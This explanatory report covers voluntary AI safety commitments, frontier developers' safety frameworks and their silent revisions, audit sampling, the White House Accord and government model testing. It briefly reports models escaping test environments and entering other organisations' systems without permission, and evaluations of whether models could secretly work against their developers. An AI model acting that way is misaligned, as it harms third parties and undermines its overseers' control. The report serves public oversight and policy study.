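| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The study gives two averages for the commitment on model weights because it gives Palantir zero in the introduction but full marks in the detailed results.

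A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. It does not show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and say nothing publicly about it for security reasons, and some of the companies hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

The scores can also overstate what companies have done. Half of them made no audio or image models, so they met the commitment to mark the output of such models without doing anything. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had agreements that let the institute test their models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although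 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. The members are large developers that may have done much of this work anyway, so the gap doesn't show that membership or the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps them promote their products.

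The wording of the commitments makes it hard to say what would have counted as a breach. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never overtook its competitors could argue that the commitments did not apply to it. The study by Wang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the public could not verify about half of what the companies promised, but much weaker evidence of how much they failed to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did.

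### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The total had reached 20 by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which was much easier to check.

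Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every available version of the twelve frameworks, and their dates suggest that the Paris deadline mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Seven of the other nine companies published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025, within about a week of the Paris meeting.

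Commitments to publish a document by a fixed date seem to have worked better than the general promises of 2023. But they worked only in getting frameworks published, which is little evidence that companies followed them. A missing document also doesn't prove that a company ignored the risks. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that signed a separate set of industry commitments in China, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

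### What a safety framework promises

Most safety frameworks consist of conditional promises, usually called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general form in 2024, argued that people could agree on such promises even if they disagreed about how soon the dangers would arrive. Companies could also try them voluntarily before governments wrote them into law.

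Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, helped develop it. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, if a model could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would have to meet the ASL-3 standard, which required stronger protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

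Anthropic acted on this promise in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them.

An if-then commitment demands little of a company until a model comes near the threshold. Stopping is most expensive at that point, because the company has already paid for most of the training and competitors may be about to release similar models. The company can relax the commitment before then by raising the threshold, testing less often, or weakening the required response. Someone who checks only whether the framework still covers biological weapons would miss these changes.

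### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a much narrower promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

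| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need stronger security | Pause training until the security is in place | Delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Weights it cannot secure | Delete them as a last resort | No such commitment |
| When to assess risk in full | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
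| Dangers without a defined threshold | Keep a list of capabilities to investigate | No such commitment |
| Future safety work | No public roadmap | Publish a roadmap of non-binding goals and grade progress openly |
| Review by outsiders | No outside review of Risk Reports | Outside experts review Risk Reports in certain circumstances |

Effective compute measures training by combining computing power with the efficiency of the methods. A Risk Report explains how a model's capabilities, the ways someone could misuse it and the safeguards relate to one another, and gives an assessment of the overall risk. When Anthropic introduced the policy, it said its current models did not yet require outside review of these reports, although it was already piloting such reviews.

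Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

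Anthropic also said it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

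METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, a "frog-boiling effect" in which no single step is alarming enough to make anyone stop.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise, but it also means the promise to pause was weaker than many readers had believed.

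The ambiguity of the tests is not a convincing reason to give up the pause, because Anthropic had already found a reasonable way to deal with it in 2025, by applying the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Competition is a better reason, since a pause by one developer might only let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the original promise was partly meant to set an example for them. The company kept its promise at ASL-3, where it could meet the requirements at reasonable cost, and dropped the pause before reaching levels where meeting them alone might have been impossible.

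Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another company released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to that of competitors' models. All three companies had promised in Seoul not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, whatever anyone else did. That promise constrains them much less if the thresholds rise to match the riskiest competitor, though the companies could argue that the Seoul text let them set the thresholds themselves.

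### How many changes companies identify

Zhu compared successive versions of the safety frameworks to find out how fully developers described their own revisions. Seven of the 12 developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced each commitment through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For eight pairs, the developer published some account of the changes, such as a list or a blog post. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published none.

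A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, who had to carry it out, or how much the developer would disclose. Rewording with the same force did not count. Each material change then went into one of these groups:

- **Identified:** a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly identified:** the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject, but not the direction or substance of the change.
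- **Unidentified:** the account did not point to the change even in general terms.

Real examples show how these differ:

| Revision | What changed | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | For "high"-risk models, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations" | Stated the change outright |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | It would discuss improvements every 12 months instead of every 6 | Said it was "adjusting" the schedule, so partly identified |
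| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI speeding up AI research lost its numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress | Said the definitions were "sharpened", so partly identified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A promise to keep enabling outside research and government access became discretionary testing by third parties | Did not mention it |
| xAI, June 2026 | A numerical limit on dishonest answers became a qualitative standard | No account |

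Zhu's main measure is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the account did not identify. The strict version counts partly identified changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. For the eight revisions with an account, which contained 392 material changes:

Strict rate = (unidentified + partly identified) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = unidentified ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

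Accounts therefore identified 36% of the changes clearly, hinted at another 34%, and left out the remaining 30%. Anyone could find even these "silent" changes by comparing the new versions with the old ones, since the new versions were public. But few people will compare two long documents line by line, particularly if a summary seems to explain what changed.

The rate also depends on what counts as one change. If a developer splits a paragraph of safeguards into ten commitments and rewrites all of them, a one-line summary can leave ten changes unidentified. When Zhu counted changes by section instead, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate was 20%.

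Anthropic's account of the changes in its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 was by far the longest in the study, at over 14,000 words, yet it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Even on the lenient measure, 27 of those 58 went unidentified, including the removal of the list of capabilities to investigate. Anthropic did clearly explain that it was giving up the unconditional pause.

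Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked, for five of its other revisions. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes, while the company's prose descriptions clearly identified only three. Developers also replaced files nine times without giving the document a new version label. Most of these edits were trivial, but in one, Meta removed the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covered, so models that only equalled the best existing ones were no longer in scope.

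### Whether the frameworks are getting weaker

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, including xAI's. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stayed between 67% and 78% when Zhu left out any one developer, so the result did not depend on any single company.

But the 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, and a developer that replaces old rules with better ones can score badly on this measure. Suppose a framework contains ten commitments, and the company removes three that no longer work and adds four stricter ones on other subjects. All three of the changes to existing commitments count as weakenings, giving a share of 100%, even though the company may have improved its policy. If the new commitments are included, 230 of the 480 changes in Zhu's table, or 48%, were weakenings. (The text of the study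 counts 479, which makes no practical difference.)

Neither figure measures whether the frameworks became safer overall. Each change counts equally, so giving up a promise to pause training weighs the same as holding a review less often. A new commitment counts whether the developer says it "must" or only "may" do something. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments, about a third of the total. Under Zhu's rules, a change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counted as a weakening. Without these 54 mixed changes, 70% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings.

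Developers also described weakenings less clearly than other changes. On the strict measure, they left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers were about as likely to say nothing about a strengthening as about a weakening. The gap on the strict measure comes from changes they mentioned vaguely, as when Microsoft said it was "adjusting" its schedule without saying that reviews would be half as frequent.

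The gap in clarity was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account. However, only 54 strengthenings had an account, and four of the revisions had four or fewer strengthenings each. For version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which had four strengthenings, the figures were 77% and 75%. The pattern is suggestive, but a few more revisions could change it.

The coding is another reason for caution. One of Anthropic's Claude models first classified the study's 710 commitments. Zhu, the sole author, wrote the rules and settled disputed cases. Other runs of the same model and two further Claude models checked the work, but no other person did so independently. Two Anthropic revisions produced 42% of the changes with an account, so Anthropic's own models helped judge how well the company had reported its changes. This may not have biased the results, but checks by people or by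 other companies' models would make them more convincing.

The models mostly agreed on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but they disagreed more often about whether an account had identified a change. On this question, the two additional models' agreement with Zhu was about 0.6 in a sample of 50 commitments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

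After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more reliable. The share of weakenings also changed little, from 77% to 75%.

Nobody has used the same method to measure how well standards bodies or companies in other industries describe their revisions, so a rate of 64% could be unusually high or ordinary. Zhu does not claim that developers hid changes on purpose. The people who write a summary may focus on the new features they are proud of.

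### Telling adaptation from erosion

A revision that weakens a clause may still improve the standard. To judge this, a reader can first ask what the old clause was for and whether anything now serves the same purpose. In 2024, Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to assess its models every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Its 2026 framework replaces this schedule with assessments before and after launch. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but a company could reasonably argue that assessing models around launch matters more than following a fixed schedule. By contrast, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold without substituting another number, which left outsiders with less to check.

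A commitment that disappears from one document may have moved to another. Anthropic removed its promises about auditing its security from the Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, and the closest text is now in a separate compliance document. In the old text, Anthropic expected independent testing by renowned experts, whereas the new text says more generally that the controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document from its website, so readers cannot check its published list of changes against them.

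The reason for a change also matters. A developer that has learned something can usually say which test failed or what it tried in practice, as Anthropic did when it explained why its biological tests no longer settled the question. Microsoft said it was holding fewer reviews to align with "regulatory obligations", which does not address whether the longer interval is safe. At the pace of progress described earlier, the length of task that agents can handle would double about three times in those 12 months. EU rules set a minimum of one review a year, and Microsoft may have treated this minimum as a sufficient schedule.

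The timing of a revision can be hard to interpret. A company that relaxes a rule just as its models approach the threshold where the rule would apply may be avoiding the burden of compliance, or it may have only just learned that the rule doesn't work. The second explanation is more believable if the company keeps the rule until it has a tested replacement. It is also more suspicious when several competitors relax similar rules, unless the companies can point to shared evidence and not only to each other.

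None of this is possible if readers don't know what changed. Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment, together with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. California and the EU already require explanations of revisions, but not a list of this kind. For Microsoft's change, an entry might be:

*Review of the framework: at least every 12 months, previously every 6. Weaker. Reason: to match the interval in European rules.*

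Listing a revision's material changes would take a few minutes. Even 86 changes would fill only a few pages, and the company's staff presumably discussed the important ones before approving the new text. A list would also help auditors, who might otherwise check a company against its current policy without noticing that the company used to promise more.

Zhu suggests that a redline would meet the duty automatically, but a redline does not show which changes matter or whether they make a commitment stronger or weaker. In the redline Zhu examined, neither the marked text nor Anthropic's descriptions stated the direction of two of the five changes. A developer could also hide a serious weakening among hundreds of trivial edits in a redline, or decide that it was not material and leave it out of a list. Providing both a redline and a short list would probably be best, since readers could use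 the redline to find anything missing from the list.

The Midas Project, a non-profit organisation, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. But outsiders can only infer why a company made a change, and they may not find it until long after it takes effect.

A clear list of changes can give customers, employees and legislators a chance to object while the developer might still reconsider, particularly if it publishes the list before the new version of its framework takes effect. But a list would not prevent a developer from weakening its framework. Meta announced plainly that it would no longer automatically withhold "high"-risk models, then made the change.

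## How compliance with a voluntary standard is checked

Conformity assessment is meant to show whether a company does what it has promised. ISO and IEC write standards but don't check whether companies follow them. The companies themselves, their customers, and firms that sell audits do the checking.

### From self-declaration to accreditation

| Level | Evidence examined | Who pays | What a pass shows |
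|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Whatever the company decides to look at | The company | The company is willing to claim that it complies |
| Review by a customer | Questionnaires, documents, sometimes a visit | The customer, plus the supplier's time | The supplier satisfied this customer, for this customer's purposes |
| Certification by an outside body | Records, interviews and observed work, within an agreed scope | The company | The auditors found no serious unresolved failure in what they sampled |
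| Accreditation of the certification body | The body's procedures, files and staff qualifications, and some of its audits | The certification body, which passes the cost on | The body is competent and impartial enough to certify others |

A self-declaration takes little effort, and a company that has checked its own compliance honestly may know more about it than any outside assessor could learn. But outsiders can't distinguish an honest declaration from a careless one. Much of what frontier developers publish about following their safety frameworks is self-declaration.

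A large customer can ask harder questions than an auditor because it can refuse to buy, but it usually keeps the answers private. A supplier with 200 business customers may also have to fill in 200 similar questionnaires, whereas all 200 customers can use the result of a single certification audit.

Those customers then have to trust the certifier. In many countries, little prevents a new firm from selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates after a one-day visit. To deal with this, national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, examine certifiers and watch some of their audits. A certificate from an unaccredited firm can look much like one from an accredited firm, so a careful buyer checks who accredited the certifier.

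### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Suppose a company that develops software agents wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. It agrees on a scope and a fee with a certification body. The auditors first read the company's policies, risk assessments and list of controls to see whether it is ready. They then return to check whether staff work as the documents describe. They interview engineers, ask for the records behind particular decisions, and might follow one incident from the first report to the fix. The company has to correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, but the auditors can accept a plan to fix a minor one. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

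ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that issue these certificates. It builds on general rules for certifiers, which forbid them from advising a client on a management system they will audit and require someone other than the auditors to make the final decision. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

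Certifiers had started work before these rules existed. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited American firm, had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. These cases don't show that the auditors made a mistake, because the audit assessed how the company manages its AI work, not whether a model can get out of a test environment.

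A certificate therefore leaves out most of what an outsider would want to know about a particular model. Auditors confirm that the company has a procedure for testing what its models can do, but they don't repeat the tests. They may check that a safeguard exists and that staff monitor it, but not try to break it themselves. They check the company's decisions against its own criteria for acceptable risk, which may be too lax. The certificate also stays valid if the company releases a much more capable model a month after the audit, even though no auditor has looked at how the company handled that release.

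### Twenty records or fifty-nine

Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the agent company has 3,000 records of risk assessments and 5% of them breach a requirement, for example because nobody with the authority to accept the risk signed them. As with clean test runs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all fine is about 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

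1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 records this is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%. To get to 95%, the auditor needs 59 records. Rarer breaches require much larger samples:

| Share of records that breach | Sample of 20 | Sample of 59 | Sample of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

Finding no breach in a sample of 20 records is weak evidence of compliance. Even if one record in twenty breached the requirement, an auditor would see no breach in 36% of such samples.

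These figures hold only if the auditor picks the records at random. If the company picks them, it can hand over 59 of its 2,850 compliant records, and the auditor's chance of finding a breach falls from 95% to zero. An honest company can also bias the sample, since a helpful compliance manager might ask the best-organised team for some examples. If only 1% of that team's records breach the requirement, a sample of 59 finds a breach 45% of the time, and a clean result is little evidence about the other teams.

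The auditor can avoid this by drawing record numbers at random from a complete list. The list also needs checking, because an auditor who samples only existing records can't discover that a risk assessment was never written. The auditor could start from records the company keeps for other reasons, such as its computing bills or its list of released versions, and ask for the risk assessment for each entry.

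Random sampling also has a weakness, because it gives a missing signature on a minor chatbot update the same weight as one on a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Auditors often add records they consider important, which is sensible, but the percentages above don't apply to those records.

Tests of models have a similar problem, because a developer whose model has already learned the questions has in effect chosen the sample. The data company Scale AI and NIST's AI centre built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, to measure how much models help with work that could be used for good or harm. They keep the data private so that models can't learn it in advance, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

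### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of text. Each company agreed to four layers of checking:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
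2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already undergo similar checks through internal audits, management reviews and outside auditors. But a certifier works from a published list of requirements, which the accord lacks. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer could therefore do better with modest controls that work than with ambitious ones that sometimes fail.

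The text also doesn't name auditors or specify their qualifications, what would make them independent, or which methods they should use. As National Law Review points out, companies have no duty to publish the results, no agency supervises them, and they face no penalty for doing nothing. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps. However, joint standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to codify the accord's steps in law "over time".

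In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so these rules would probably bring her company business. Her criticism of the text is still accurate, and National Law Review, which has no such stake, reached much the same conclusion.

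### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company. According to Elbadil's Arabic-language news report *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the METR team has laptops, office space and the company's internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged staff to talk to the team as openly as they would to colleagues.

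On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
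| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds |

OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Under the November agreements, assessors get the resources that OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This access is extensive, but someone with an employee's access can also come across problems that nobody asked about.

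On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
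| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have had the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards an auditor could check. The committees may also have to review compliance before anyone has had time to audit it. Their first meetings will probably show whether the four layers exist, and later meetings may show how well the layers work.

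Few outsiders can check whether companies comply. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

### Government testing before release

A government laboratory can test the model itself, which a management-system auditor does not do. In the United States, NIST's AI centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI, does this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the centre since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the two older ones had been renegotiated to fit the administration's AI plans.

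The five agreements let the centre examine models before and after release. Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can measure everything a model can do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can be classified. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

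This number measures activity, but not how many serious problems the testers found or whether any developer delayed a release because of them. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal basis when Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported on them. The five companies also differ from the group that later signed the accord. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five.

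At the time of the May announcement, the White House was reportedly considering mandatory review before release. The executive order Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 4 August officials had finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but if the whole framework is secret, outsiders cannot judge what a developer has agreed to or what passing would mean.

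According to the Associated Press, the centre has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent head, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence, but critics worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings to help the industry.

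Britain's experience shows how fragile voluntary access can be. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold the models from British testers until it finished its own review. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). He had no legal power to require access, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

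### Auditors who depend on the company

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a different one next year. Good evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where the law requires many factories to hire pollution auditors. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

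The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The plants also faced a regulator with real powers. Still, the experiment gives strong reason to doubt that professional pride is enough to keep auditors honest when their clients can replace them.

METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment for its assessments, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it relies on companies for access to their models and for computing credits to run them. The Associated Press notes that the developers can limit this access or do without the evaluations altogether. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that still lack a settled source of funding. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which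 lets it compare the two but also means that a mistake or blind spot at one small organisation could affect both.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Desai adds another test, whether the assessor helped design the controls under review. METR helped develop Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so by that test readers should at least know about the connection. METR's policy director still voiced concern about the 2026 version. Accounting firms and certifiers have detailed rules for such cases, but AI evaluators mostly set their own.

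An evaluator's independence also depends on who controls the final text. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could allow for it, but they couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR is better in this respect. According to Elbadil, the company sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still ask METR to remove specific information, such as sensitive customer data, but METR may tell the public that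 it removed something, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

Some confidentiality is necessary. A report that explained exactly how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same, and an assessor that leaked trade secrets would soon lose its access. But confidentiality rules can discourage staff from talking to assessors. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A written rule on what employees may tell an assessor, agreed before the work starts, would help prevent such disputes.

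### From audit findings to the next version

An audit report helps one company correct its own mistakes. Findings from many audits can also show what is wrong with the standard. Suppose a certifier has audited 40 companies against the same text:

| Pattern in the findings | Likely explanation | Possible change to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| One company fails a requirement | The company has a problem | None |
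| Most companies fail the same requirement | It is unclear or impractical | Rewrite it or add guidance |
| Auditors reach different verdicts on similar evidence | The wording is too vague to check | Say what counts as evidence |
| Every company passes, but incidents continue | The requirement misses the cause, or companies can meet it on paper | Add a test of results |

The last pattern is the most important for safety and the easiest to miss, because an auditor who finds no failures has nothing to report. Detecting it requires comparing audit results with incident data, and different organisations usually hold the two.

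Auditors who sit on standards committees already bring their general experience, but they can't share their clients' files because certifiers have to keep what they learn confidential. A certifier with hundreds of clients can still publish aggregate figures, such as the share of companies that failed each clause. This works badly for frontier AI. If a certifier reported that one of the accord's six signatories had failed to contain an agent during a large training run, journalists would probably identify the company within days. Findings about frontier developers may therefore be useful only if the developers agree to let assessors name them in published reports, as Anthropic has with METR.

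More frequent audits would also help. Desai describes a joint service now available from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the company behind AIUC-1, a standard updated every quarter. Accountants examine a company's security controls, and testers retest its agents every quarter. The tests could then reveal a new weakness within about three months, and the next edition of the standard could cover it soon afterwards.

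Under the accord, auditors send their reports to each company's own board committee. The companies have also promised to write standards together, but they have not promised to bring the reports to the meetings where they write them.

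## How law gives voluntary standards legal effect

No one can fine signatories for ignoring the accord, but a voluntary document can gain legal force when a statute or court refers to it. A law may presume that companies following a standard meet its requirements, or give them a defence. It may also require companies to publish their own rules and follow them, or require an audit. Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and consumer-protection agencies can act against a company that falsely claims to follow one.

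### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The European standards that supply the AI Act's technical detail are called harmonised standards. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to one "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements. The presumption applies once the Commission has cited the standard, and only to the requirements the standard covers.

Suppose a cited standard requires providers of hiring software to test the software's accuracy on at least 1,000 past applications. A provider that can show it ran these tests doesn't have to prove that its method was good enough. A regulator who thinks the software is too inaccurate despite the tests has to explain why. Because this standard covers only accuracy, the provider still needs another standard, or its own evidence, to show that it meets the Act's rules on human oversight. EN 18286 is similarly limited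 to quality management.

Providers of some biometric systems can assess their own systems instead of paying an outside body to do it, if they have applied harmonised standards in full.

A company can legally ignore the standard and meet the requirements in another way, but it has to justify its method to the authorities, and a small company may find this more expensive than following the standard. A company that doesn't meet the requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). The presumption also doesn't stop the authorities from ordering a provider to fix or withdraw a system that follows every standard but still threatens people's safety.

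### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, before any harmonised standard for them existed. The Commission had published a Code of Practice written by independent experts the month before. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

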